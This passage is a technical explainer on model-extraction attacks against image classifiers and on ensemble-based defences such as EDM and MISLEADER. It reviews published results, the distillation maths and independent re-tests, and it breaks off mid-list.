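# Ensembles of distilled models as a defence against model extraction

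## How a model is copied through its answers, and how a copy is judged

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records its answers, and trains a new model on them, without seeing the original's internal workings. Any company that sells access to a model over the internet runs this risk, because it has to give customers the model's answers.

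One proposed defence replaces the original model on the public interface with an ensemble, which is a group of models that do the same task. In some designs, the provider makes these models by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The aim is that anyone who trains a copy on the ensemble's answers gets a worse model than the original, while ordinary customers notice little difference. Most of the tests so far involve small image classifiers, and the designers of the defences ran most of them.

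### The teacher, the clone and the budget

The teacher is the model the provider wants to protect (research papers also call it the "target" or "victim"). The clone is the attacker's copy. A surrogate is a model the provider distils from the teacher to answer queries in its place.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how customers of the big cloud platforms typically pay per query and see only inputs and outputs, not the model's architecture or parameters. An attacker has the same access as any other paying customer. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) presents the attack in two steps. The attacker queries the teacher with a set of images, then trains a copy on the image-answer pairs. This attacker knows nothing about the teacher's internals or training data, or even what the classes mean. The paper still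 estimates that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service can cost as little as $30.

The query budget is the number of queries an attacker can make. It matters because queries cost money and a provider may notice a customer who sends millions of them. Budgets in the experiments below range from 250 to 20 million.

### What an answer contains, and how distillation uses it

A classifier with $K$ classes first computes a raw score $z_i$, the logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

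$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

An answer that gives the whole list (cat 90%, dog 9%, truck 1%) is called a soft label, and one that gives only "cat" is called a hard label. An interface can also return something in between, such as the top five classes with their scores. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) write in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that an attack should generally work better when the answers reveal more.

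Soft labels are valuable because the small probabilities carry information too. A picture that gets 9% for dog and 1% for truck tells the copier something about how the teacher separates all three classes. Distillation usually brings this out with a temperature $T$ that divides the logits before the softmax:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. At $T = 2$ the 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the example become roughly 70, 22 and 7, so the also-rans weigh more in training. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, a defence built from distilled surrogates, use the standard form of the loss. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the true label, it is

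$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(q, y) + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\right)$$

Here CE, the cross-entropy, penalises the student for giving the true class a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher's answers count relative to the true labels, and the factor $T^2$ offsets the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

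An attacker can do much the same from outside. The attacker doesn't need the logits, because raising each published probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one gives exactly $p^{(T)}$. The attacker usually lacks the true labels and, more importantly, the teacher's training images. If the teacher returns only hard labels, there are no probabilities to soften, so the attacker trains on the teacher's top class as if it were the true label.

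### Which inputs the attacker has

Inputs are in-distribution if they resemble the teacher's training data and out-of-distribution if they don't. The clone's accuracy depends heavily on which kind the attacker uses. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, attacked a teacher with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they queried it with CIFAR-100, a hundred-class set drawn from the same larger image collection, the clone reached 93.5%. It reached at most 66.6% with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and at most 37.2% with the handwritten digits of MNIST.

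The difficulty of the task also matters. When the same researchers attacked a teacher that recognises house numbers, they trained a clone with over 84% accuracy using only images of random noise.

At the other extreme, the attacker has the right images and lacks only their labels. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker the teacher's own CIFAR-10 training images, without labels, and a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. With 250 queries, the clone reached 87.98% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 95.75%. The assumption is generous to the attacker, but the result shows how few queries copying can take when the data are good.

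### Four attacks that recur in the tests

KnockoffNets, the attack of Orekondy and colleagues, is data-based: the attacker queries the teacher with a large set of real, loosely related images from another collection. It takes tens of thousands of queries and yields a clone that does the teacher's task, even if the clone has a different architecture. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, ran it with a budget of 50,000 queries. Querying a CIFAR-10 teacher that had 94.8% accuracy with CIFAR-100 images gave them a clone with 85.4% accuracy. Querying a clothing classifier with handwritten digits gave a clone with only 34.8% accuracy. Truong and colleagues got 93.5% with the same CIFAR pair, so clone accuracies from different papers can't be compared directly. The attack is old for this field but is still used as a test, as in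 *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA) starts from a few real in-distribution images and adds copies altered slightly to shift the clone's current prediction. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues developed it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a model err. The clone learns where the teacher's boundaries between classes run, which is why, as *D-ADD* (2025) points out, such clones classify much less accurately than those from other attacks. In tests by Kariyappa and colleagues, JBDA clones reached 88.5% accuracy on handwritten digits but 22.0% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gets 10%. A variant called JBDA-TR did no better on CIFAR-10. A defence can do very little to lower accuracy that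 is already at 22%, so JBDA on CIFAR-10 is a poor test of a defence.

DFME, the data-free attack of Truong and colleagues, needs no existing images. The attacker trains a second network, a generator, to produce pictures on which clone and teacher disagree as much as possible, and trains the clone to remove the disagreement. Improving the generator takes some knowledge of how the teacher's output changes as the picture changes. The attacker has to estimate this by comparing the teacher's soft labels for slightly different pictures, so the attack depends on soft labels and needs a huge number of queries. The clone reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, and 95.2% on house numbers with 2 million, where the teacher scored 96.2%. Those counts exclude the queries used to tune the attack, and the result may be sensitive to that tuning. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing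 Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts DFME's millions of queries with the thousands that KnockoffNets needs.

DFMS-HL, the attack Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu describe in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022), needs only hard labels. It uses the clone's slopes in place of the teacher's, so it doesn't have to estimate the teacher's. It also keeps the generated pictures spread evenly over the classes and close to a set of example images. Photographs from 40 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 worked well as examples (92.1% on CIFAR-10, with 8 million queries), as did computer-drawn triangles and ellipses on plain backgrounds (84.5%). On the harder hundred-class task, the drawn shapes gave only 43.6%, compared with 72.8% for CIFAR-10 photographs and 78.5% for the teacher. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that an attack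 that uses drawn shapes is not truly data-free. That is fair as a matter of definition, but it hardly reduces the risk to a provider, since anyone can draw shapes.

| Attack | What the attacker queries with | Answers | Queries | Clone on CIFAR-10 (teacher) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnockoffNets | Real images from another dataset | Soft or hard | 50,000 | 85.4% (94.8%) | Kariyappa and colleagues |
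| JBDA | A few in-distribution images and altered versions | Soft or hard | Up to 50,000 | 22.0% (94.8%) | Kariyappa and colleagues |
| DFME | Generated images | Soft | 20 million | 88.1% (95.5%) | Truong and colleagues |
| DFMS-HL | Generated images, guided by drawn shapes | Hard | 8 million | 84.5% (95.6%) | Sanyal and colleagues |

The table's accuracies for KnockoffNets and JBDA are for soft labels. Newer data-free attacks mostly try to reduce the query budget. *CaBaGe* (2024) lists several, including IDEAL, which aims at small budgets. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) pursue the same goal with hard labels in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*.

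### Accuracy and fidelity

How good a clone is depends on its purpose. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish thieves, who want a working model without paying to develop one, from attackers on reconnaissance, who want to study the copy to fool the original or find out what data went into it. A thief cares about task accuracy, the probability that the clone gives the true label on inputs from the task. An attacker on reconnaissance needs fidelity, the probability that the clone and teacher give the same top label on inputs from some chosen distribution, even when the teacher is wrong. The strictest goal is functional equivalence, in which the two models give identical outputs on every possible input.

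Each of the two measures limits the other, and simple counting gives the size of the limit. Suppose the teacher classifies a share $a$ of the test inputs correctly and the clone a smaller share $c$.

- Upper bound: the teacher is right and the clone wrong on at least $a - c$ of the inputs, and there they must disagree. So they agree on at most $1 - (a - c)$.
- Lower bound: the shares $a$ and $c$ have to overlap by at least $a + c - 1$ if that number is positive. On the overlap both models give the true label and therefore agree.

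Together:

$$\max(0,\; a + c - 1) \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - (a - c)$$

In an invented example, a teacher classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and its clone classifies 60 correctly. If the teacher is also right on all 60 of those images, and the two models make the same mistakes on the 10 images that both get wrong, they agree on 70 images and fidelity is 70%. If the clone instead gets right all 10 images that the teacher gets wrong, only 50 of its correct answers match the teacher's. The clone is wrong on the other 40 images that the teacher gets right, so fidelity is 50%.

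The midpoint of that range is 60%, the clone's accuracy, because the bounds equal $c \pm (1 - a)$ whenever $a + c$ is at least 1. Fidelity can therefore differ from the clone's accuracy by no more than the teacher's error rate. For a teacher that is right 95% of the time, the two numbers are within five points of each other. The measurements of Jagielski and colleagues on CIFAR-10 are well within the bounds. Their clone with 87.98% accuracy had a fidelity of 88.79%, where the bounds allow 83.7% to 92.2%, and a much weaker clone with 53.35% accuracy had a fidelity of 53.61%. So for strong teachers on easy datasets, it hardly matters which of the two a paper reports. It matters more for the hundred-class teacher above, which is 78.5% accurate, because the two could differ by more than 21 points.

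Perfect fidelity is not a sensible yardstick either. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on a small clothing dataset, Fashion-MNIST, under ideal conditions for the attacker, and changed only the random choices that every training run involves. Fidelity on the test images was about 93.4%, and only 93.7% even with the same random seeds. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still cites the 93.4% figure as the maximum for that experiment. The exact ceiling will differ from dataset to dataset. Fidelity fell to 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise, and the bounds above apply to such inputs only if someone measures accuracy on them too.

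### The defender's problem

Honest users and attackers receive the same answers. The provider doesn't know which attack is under way or what data the attacker holds, and it has to keep the service accurate for honest users. Kariyappa and colleagues require their defence to work under these conditions, but it relies on attackers sending mostly out-of-distribution inputs and customers sending mostly in-distribution ones.

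Cheng and colleagues doubt that this will hold, because large models now learn from broad public data and attackers can collect similar data, which makes their queries look like anyone else's. On this view, the defender must treat all queries alike. The result with 250 queries suggests that the worry is serious when an attacker has such data, and in that case any answer good enough for a customer is also good training material.

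Providers have other options besides ensembles. Zhao and colleagues name four families:

- perturbation, which alters the probabilities before they go out;
- watermarking, which plants a trace so that the owner can later recognise a copy;
- anomaly detection, which looks for suspicious queries;
- differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise.

They describe the field as fragmented, with no adequate theory of how extractable a model is under given constraints. Meanwhile, the list of targets has grown to include driving systems and language models with GPT-3.5-like performance. Watermarking helps only after the theft. Perturbation that leaves the top class alone doesn't reduce accuracy for honest users, but Sanyal and colleagues point out that an attack like DFMS-HL uses only the top class, so the perturbation doesn't hinder it. They also cite theoretical work by Chandrasekaran and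 colleagues, who argue that extraction is inevitable for any reasonably accurate model, even one with a randomised defence. If they are right, a defender can at most make the copy more expensive or worse. Kariyappa and colleagues try to do this by changing which model gives each answer, rather than altering the answer afterwards.

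## Sending each query to one member of a diverse ensemble

Kariyappa and colleagues introduced the idea of protecting a model with an ensemble in their defence, the Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM). EDM consists of several classifiers, five in all of the paper's tests, and only one of them answers any given query. The classifiers agree on the kind of image the service is meant for and disagree on other images. The provider trains them jointly on images with their true labels instead of distilling them from a teacher. Distilled surrogates first appeared in later designs.

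Kariyappa and Qureshi, two of EDM's designers, had already proposed a more direct defence in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019). A detector estimates how unfamiliar an input is, and the provider returns a wrong answer if the estimate is high enough. The detector makes mistakes, so honest users get somewhat less accurate answers. EDM also relies on attackers sending mostly unfamiliar images, but it has no detector and instead uses members that give different answers to such images.

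### Training the members to disagree

Each training step uses two batches of images. The first contains labelled images from the task, which every member learns to classify with the usual cross-entropy loss. The second contains unlabelled images from another source (the auxiliary out-of-distribution data), and a second loss trains the members to give different answers on them.

To do that, the designers need a measure of how alike two answers are, and they use cosine similarity. For two probability vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

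$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two members' probability vectors equals 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 if no class gets any probability from both. In a two-class task, if one member outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9), the similarity is 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. If the second member outputs (0.8, 0.2) instead, it is about 0.99. Two members that predict the same class with slightly different confidence therefore count as almost identical, and the similarity drops substantially only when they predict different classes.

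The coherence of an ensemble is the similarity of its most similar pair. The designers want to lower it, but a maximum has kinks wherever a different pair takes the lead, and training by gradient descent needs a smooth function. They replace the maximum with the log-sum-exp over all pairs of the $N$ members, where $\tilde{y}_a$ is the answer of member $a$ to an auxiliary image:

$$\mathrm{DivLoss} = \log \sum_{1 \le a < b \le N} \exp\big(\cos(\tilde{y}_a, \tilde{y}_b)\big)$$

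Suppose three members answer (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2). The three pairwise similarities are 0.22, 0.99 and 0.35, and the loss is about 1.68. Each pair's weight in training is proportional to the exponential of its similarity, so the most similar pair gets about half of the weight and the other two about a quarter each. Since these similarities always lie between 0 and 1, no pair can have more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another. In practice the loss pushes all pairs apart at once, which is closer to lowering their average similarity than the maximum.

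The full training loss adds the two parts:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{CE}(\hat{y}_i, y) + \lambda_D \,\mathrm{DivLoss}$$

$\hat{y}_i$ is member $i$'s answer to a labelled image, $y$ is the true label and $\lambda_D$ is the weight on the disagreement. The designers chose $\lambda_D$ so that the ensemble lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on the task.

The paper's appendix gives 0 as the lower bound of the diversity loss and reports that training can reach it. But five members form ten pairs, and even if all ten similarities were zero, the printed formula would give $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. Perhaps the code subtracts a constant, or perhaps the authors meant the coherence. A constant wouldn't affect the training, so the results don't depend on it.

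The number of classes limits how many members can disagree completely. For all similarities to be zero, each member needs at least one class to itself, so a ten-class task allows at most ten such members. Georgia Tech, the university of two of the designers, claimed in a news item that a provider could improve security by adding members. That may be true up to a point, but the paper reports results only for ensembles of five.

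### What the members practise on

The provider can't know which images an attacker will send, so it trains the models to disagree on a stand-in dataset and hopes they will also disagree on the attacker's images. For the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing of Fashion-MNIST, the designers used KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. For the two CIFAR tasks they used Tiny Images, a very large collection of small pictures, and for a task with 17 kinds of flowers they used ImageNet's general photographs. In each case, the attacker queried with a different dataset from the stand-in.

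On all five tasks, the disagreement carried over to the attacker's queries, where the coherence of EDM was much lower than that of five models trained without the diversity loss. The CIFAR test was easier than it looks, however, because the provider had trained its models to disagree on Tiny Images, the collection that the attacker's images came from. Both CIFAR datasets are labelled selections from Tiny Images, and the attacker queried each CIFAR model with the other CIFAR dataset. A real provider could hardly count on such an overlap.

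### Choosing a member for each query

When a query $x$ arrives, the provider computes a hash $H(x)$, a whole number derived from the image, and takes the remainder after division by the number of members:

$$\text{index} = 1 + (H(x) \bmod N)$$

The designers wanted to choose the member for each query with a perceptual hash, which stays the same if someone shifts, rotates or brightens the image a little. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so an attacker could send near-copies of one image, reach all the members and average out their disagreement. The designers also wanted to keep the hash secret, so that nobody outside could tell which member had answered.

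Their solution is to use another image classifier, trained on an unrelated task. For CIFAR and the flowers it was a small network with three layers that reads house numbers. Given a photograph of a frog, this network still names some digit with some level of confidence. The digit is meaningless, but it is always the same for the same photograph and usually the same for a slightly altered one. If $c$ is the digit, $p$ its probability and $M$ the number of classes in the secret task, the hash is

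$$H(x) = m\,c + \left\lfloor \frac{M p - 1}{M - 1}\, m \right\rfloor$$

The second term splits each class into $m$ parts by confidence, which spreads queries more evenly over the members. With the designers' values, $M = 10$ and $m = 2$, the split is at a probability of 0.55. If the network classifies the frog as a 7 with probability 0.6, $H = 15$ and the first member answers. If the probability is 0.5, $H = 14$ and the fifth member answers.

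To check how stable the hash was, the designers took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, made 10,000 randomly altered versions of each and recorded which member every version would reach. Most versions of an image went to the same member. A cryptographic hash and an older perceptual hash based on the frequencies in an image both scattered the versions more widely.

EDM always gives the same answer to the same image, however many times an attacker sends it. Its answers look erratic only to someone who doesn't know the hash. Some later papers, including one by Sanyal and colleagues, say that EDM introduces randomness into the predictions, which is a little misleading.

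### Why this should spoil the clone

Each member is a continuous function, so a small change in the image causes only a small change in the answer. The provider serves a patchwork of five such functions. The borders between them lie wherever the house-number reader's prediction changes, and are unrelated to the differences between frogs and lorries. Crossing a border makes little difference on ordinary images, because the members agree there. On unfamiliar images, the answer can jump from "frog" to "lorry" between two pictures that differ little in the features that distinguish frogs from lorries.

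Extraction with out-of-distribution inputs works because a single model's boundary between two classes continues smoothly into regions with no real examples of either. An attacker can trace the boundary there, and the clone, which is also a smooth function, extends it back to where the real examples are. Kariyappa and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane, where the attacker queries only points away from the training data. If the target is a single linear model, the clone learns almost the same boundary. If the target uses a hash to choose between two models that both separate the training data but disagree elsewhere, the clone learns no meaningful boundary.

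Suppose the clone cannot tell which member answered each query. For similar images, it then receives a mixture of the members' outputs, and predicting the average of that mixture minimises its cross-entropy. If two members return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) equally often, the average is (0.5, 0.5), and the clone learns nothing about the classes. If they return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the average is (0.85, 0.15), which is about as useful for training as either output alone. On this reasoning, routing harms the clone only to the extent that the members disagree, so routing queries among five models that agree should give almost no protection.

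### Results against KnockoffNets

Kariyappa and colleagues tested EDM on five image datasets with a budget of 50,000 queries. They assumed that the attacker knew the members' architecture and used it for the clone. The table gives the clone accuracy they reported after the KnockoffNets attack, in per cent. The "ordinary ensemble" has the same number of members as EDM, trained without the diversity loss.

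| Task | Attacker's images | Single model, soft labels | Ordinary ensemble, soft labels | EDM, soft labels | Single model, hard labels | EDM, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 90.18 | 88.04 | 51.34 | 61.20 | 41.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 34.76 | 30.11 | 15.28 | 28.60 | 15.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.39 | 84.25 | 68.50 | 73.64 | 54.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 53.04 | 50.44 | 41.16 | 28.50 | 24.69 |
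| Flowers-17 | Indoor scenes | 69.85 | 54.78 | 30.15 | 56.25 | 28.68 |

With soft labels, the clone's accuracy drops by 12 to 40 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of "up to 39.7%" is the drop on the flower dataset. On CIFAR-10 the clone still classifies more than two thirds of the test images correctly, so Georgia Tech's statement that EDM makes a high-accuracy clone "almost impossible" overstates even the designers' own results.

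EDM also works when the provider returns only hard labels, unlike many defences that alter the probabilities. The members' top classes differ, so discarding the probabilities doesn't reveal the right answer. EDM lowers the clone's accuracy less with hard labels than with soft ones, except on CIFAR-10, where the drop is about 19 points with hard labels and 17 with soft ones. On CIFAR-100, the clone reaches only 28.50% accuracy when a single undefended model returns just the top class, compared with 41.16% when EDM returns full probabilities. Returning only the top class would also deny honest users the probabilities.

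The designers tested whether an attacker could get around the defence by training a larger clone, with the capacity to fit all those jumps. On CIFAR-10 the larger clone reached 67.52%, slightly below the original clone, and on MNIST and CIFAR-100 it gained about two points. On the flowers it fell to 9.93%. The paper describes this as similar to the original result, but it is 20 points lower, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of the defence. On the other three datasets, the size of the clone doesn't seem to be what limits the attacker.

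The designers also doubled the budget to 100,000 queries, and again the clones improved little. Their accuracy rose from 41.16% to 44.60% on CIFAR-100 and fell by about a point on CIFAR-10. But this is weak evidence about a patient attacker, because the largest dataset the attacker had contained only 70,000 images, and the attack stopped when the images ran out. For the flowers, the attacker had 15,620 indoor scenes, according to *D-ADD*'s description of the dataset. These were too few to use up even the original budget, and the figures for the two budgets are identical.

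### Several models without the diversity loss

The most informative column in the table is the one for the ordinary ensemble, where the provider has the same number of models and chooses among them in the same way, but does nothing to make them disagree. The clone's accuracy falls by 2.1 points on MNIST, compared with 38.8 for EDM, and by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.9. The diversity loss therefore accounts for more than nine tenths of EDM's protection on these two tasks.

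This fits the calculation with the averages. Models that learn the same task from the same labels tend to make similar guesses about unfamiliar images also, and a clone trained on a mixture of those guesses still performs well. A provider therefore can't expect much protection from training a few extra models and rotating among them.

The exception is the flower dataset, where the ordinary ensemble lowers the clone's accuracy from 69.85% to 54.78%, more than a third of the reduction EDM achieves. The paper doesn't say why. One possible reason is that the dataset is small, with only 80 images of each type of flower, or 1,360 in all. With so few examples, separately trained models may differ a good deal on unfamiliar images even when they aren't trained to disagree. If that is right, an ordinary ensemble would help most where training data is scarce, but nobody has tested this directly on EDM.

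EDM also does better than the earlier defence, Adaptive Misinformation, on four of the five tasks. At the same accuracy for honest users, the clone's accuracy on MNIST was 83.5% under Adaptive Misinformation and 51.34% under EDM. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 77.2% and 68.50%. Adaptive Misinformation did slightly better only on the flowers task, where it held the clone to 27.2%, compared with 30.15% under EDM. Because EDM leaves the answers unaltered, a provider could combine it with a defence that perturbs them. The designers suggest this but don't report testing it.

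### Attacks that start from real examples

JBDA, which starts from a few real images and alters them step by step, mostly evades this defence. With soft labels, EDM lowered the JBDA clone's accuracy from 88.48% to 79.04% on MNIST, but only from 73.28% to 72.34% on Fashion-MNIST, where the variant JBDA-TR produced a slightly better clone with the defence than without it (74.17% against 73.27%). With hard labels, the JBDA clone's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell modestly, from 70.97% to 66.50%. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the flowers dataset, the JBDA clones are too weak to test a defence.

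The designers suggest that altered versions of real images may not cause large jumps in the answers. This makes sense because the altered images stay close to the region where the members agree, and because the perceptual hash tends to send an image and its altered versions to the same member. The hash therefore gives JBDA consistent answers, even though it also stops an attacker from collecting all five members' answers to one image.

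If the attacker can choose the best of the three attacks for each task, EDM no longer protects the Fashion-MNIST clothing classifier. EDM lowers the accuracy of the KnockoffNets clone from 35% to 15%, but an attacker with a few photographs of clothes would do better with JBDA, which produces a clone with over 70% accuracy with or without EDM. On MNIST, the protection shrinks from 39 points to 11 (the best clone of the single model reaches 90.18% accuracy, and the best clone of EDM reaches 79.04%). KnockoffNets remains the best attack on the other three tasks, so the table's figures for those tasks still apply.

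The paper has no results for data-free attacks. Generated pictures are unfamiliar, so the members should disagree on them. But DFME compares the answers it gets for slightly different pictures, and the perceptual hash would send most of those pictures to the same member.

### Re-tests by others

There seems to be only one independent re-test of EDM. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Isolation and Induction*, propose a rival defence that trains a single model to give attackers uninformative answers, and they ran EDM for comparison, working from its published code. They had an interest in EDM not looking too good, as the designers had in the opposite. The budget was again 50,000 queries, but they used larger standard networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and partly different data. These are their results for KnockoffNets with soft labels, as clone accuracy in per cent:

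| Task | Attacker's images | ResNet-18, undefended | ResNet-18, EDM | VGG-16, undefended | VGG-16, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters (ResNet-18) | 99.39 | 98.90 | 99.52 | 98.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten characters (ResNet-18) | 71.58 | 21.42 | 64.35 | 21.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (ResNet-18) | 79.55 | 72.30 | 82.35 | 69.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | 50.89 | 43.78 | 35.89 | 29.34 |

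On MNIST, the defence lowered the clone's accuracy by 39 points in Kariyappa and colleagues' test but by only half a point in Guo and colleagues', where the clone was nearly perfect. The most likely reason is the attacker's data. Kariyappa and colleagues queried the digit classifier with pictures of clothes, while Guo and colleagues used handwritten letters. Letters consist of the same kinds of strokes as digits, so the ensemble's members have presumably learned to agree on much of what they contain, even though the provider had again trained them to disagree on handwritten Japanese characters. The two papers also used different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Still, someone who wants to copy a digit classifier would think of using letters before pictures of clothes.

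On Fashion-MNIST the defence works better than in the original paper, with the clone losing 50 points on ResNet-18. Handwriting is a poor substitute for clothes, and here the members evidently do disagree on it. The defence also works on both CIFAR datasets, but the effect is mostly weaker than in the original paper. On ResNet-18 the clone loses 7 points on each task, compared with 17 and 12 originally. Guo and colleagues trained the members to disagree using TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, rather than Tiny Images, the collection from which both CIFAR datasets come. That may explain part of the difference, but VGG-16 lost 12 points on CIFAR-10 with the same method, so the architecture matters too.

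EDM's advantage over Adaptive Misinformation mostly disappeared in the ResNet-18 tests. The two defences were within a point of each other on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and EDM was 3 points better on CIFAR-10. Adaptive Misinformation was far better on CIFAR-100, where it held the clone to 24.07% accuracy, compared with 43.78% for EDM.

Guo and colleagues also found no consistent benefit against JBDA, which they started from 150 training images. On Fashion-MNIST, EDM lowered the ResNet-18 clone's accuracy from 71.09% to 70.08%. On MNIST, the clone of EDM was more accurate than the clone of the undefended model (79.34% against 73.00%). With VGG-16, EDM lowered the MNIST clone's accuracy from 76.62% to 61.28% when the attacker had soft labels, but raised it from 43.32% to 69.79% with hard labels. Such large swings in both directions suggest that a single JBDA run on MNIST is too noisy to show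 whether EDM helps.

The EDM column in *D-ADD*'s comparison of defences was almost certainly copied from Kariyappa and colleagues' paper, so it is probably not a second re-test. Its five figures match theirs to the second decimal, although the two papers' figures for undefended clones differ. For the flowers, the undefended clone has 82.35% accuracy in *D-ADD* and 69.85% in the original paper, yet both give 30.15% for EDM. Subtracting *D-ADD*'s EDM figure from its undefended figure would give a drop of 52 points on the flowers, which no experiment has found.

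## Answering with the average of several distilled surrogates

EDM hardly protected the digit classifier in Guo and colleagues' test, where the attacker queried with handwritten letters. EDM relies on queries that look unlike the classifier's normal inputs, and handwritten letters look too much like digits. Cheng and colleagues designed MISLEADER to work without relying on unusual queries. The provider distils three surrogates from the teacher while also training each one to resist copying by a simulated attacker. All three surrogates answer every query in the teacher's place, and the customer gets the average of their probabilities.

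There are good reasons not to assume that an attacker's queries will look unusual. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) notes that early attackers queried with in-distribution images, and that some of this work gave the attacker the teacher's own training set. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a different defence, objects to systems that watch for suspicious queries because some attackers' queries don't look unusual.

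*DiMEx* (2026) still relies on this assumption. It describes an ensemble of a master model and several small models, each trained on only part of the training data. For every query, the provider calculates a consensus score, which is the fraction of small models that name the same top class as the master. If two out of five do, the score is 0.4. A score below some threshold marks the query as suspicious. The designers expect machine-generated queries to score low because the models' boundaries diverge on out-of-distribution images. Like EDM, this part of the defence fails when the models agree on the attacker's images.

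### The objective

Let $t(x)$, $s(x)$ and $c(x)$ be the answers of the teacher, a surrogate and the clone to an input $x$. A loss $\ell$ measures how far apart two answers are, and Cheng and colleagues assume that it never exceeds some number $B$. They define the agreement of two models $f$ and $g$ on inputs from a distribution $D$ as

$$U(f, g; D) = 1 - \frac{1}{B}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\ell\big(f(x), g(x)\big)$$

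Agreement is 1 if the two models always give the same answer, and 0 if they differ as much as the loss allows. With $P$ for the distribution of the training data, which stands in for honest users, and $Q$ for the distribution of the attacker's queries, the provider looks for the surrogate that solves

$$\max_{s}\; \big[\, U(t, s; P) - \lambda\, U(c, t; Q) \,\big], \qquad c = \arg\min_{c'} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,\ell\big(c'(x), s(x)\big)$$

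The first term rewards the surrogate for answering honest users as the teacher would, and the second penalises it if the attacker's clone agrees with the teacher. The equation on the right defines this clone as the best imitation the attacker can get by training on the surrogate's answers. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy for honest users the provider will give up to make the clone worse. At $\lambda = 0$, the objective is ordinary distillation.

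This is a nested optimisation problem, because the provider can't score a surrogate without knowing what clone an attacker would make of it. A data-free attack adds a third level, because the attacker also trains a generator to produce the images on which the clone and surrogate disagree most.

*Undistillable* (2021) proposed an earlier defence with a similar training objective. The provider trains a "nasty teacher" on the usual cross-entropy loss minus a weighted KL divergence between the nasty teacher and a second network. The aim is to keep the correct class on top while disturbing the probabilities of the other classes as much as possible. In MISLEADER, the second network simulates the attacker and is trained alongside the surrogate.

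### From that objective to the one the provider trains

Cheng and colleagues make two substitutions before training, the first for the attacker's images. The provider doesn't know $Q$, so it alters its own training images with random crops, mirroring, geometric distortions, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. The distribution of these altered images, $\tilde{P}$, replaces both the data-based attacker's collection and the data-free attacker's generator.

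So MISLEADER, like EDM, trains on a guess about what the attacker will send. Altered copies of the real images are a reasonable guess if the attacker has similar photographs. They are a more doubtful guess for DFMS-HL, whose generator can learn from drawn triangles and ellipses, and for DFME, whose generator starts from random numbers. Honest customers also send cropped and grey photographs, and the objective as printed has no term that keeps the surrogate close to the teacher on those.

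The second substitution changes what the provider penalises. The surrogate now solves

$$\min_{s}\,\max_{c}\; \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,\ell\big(t(x), s(x)\big) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tilde{P}}\,\ell\big(c(x), s(x)\big) \,\Big]$$

The clone's loss has a minus sign, so maximising over clones means finding the clone with the smallest loss, as an attacker would. But the second term now compares the clone with the surrogate, whereas the original objective compared it with the teacher. Cheng and colleagues present the new objective as a concrete form of the original. The objectives can conflict, as two invented cases show. In both, the teacher outputs (0.9, 0.1) for an attacker's image.

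- The surrogate answers (0.1, 0.9) and the clone copies it exactly. The clone now contradicts the teacher, which is what the original objective asks for. The trained objective gives no credit for this, because the clone's loss is zero.
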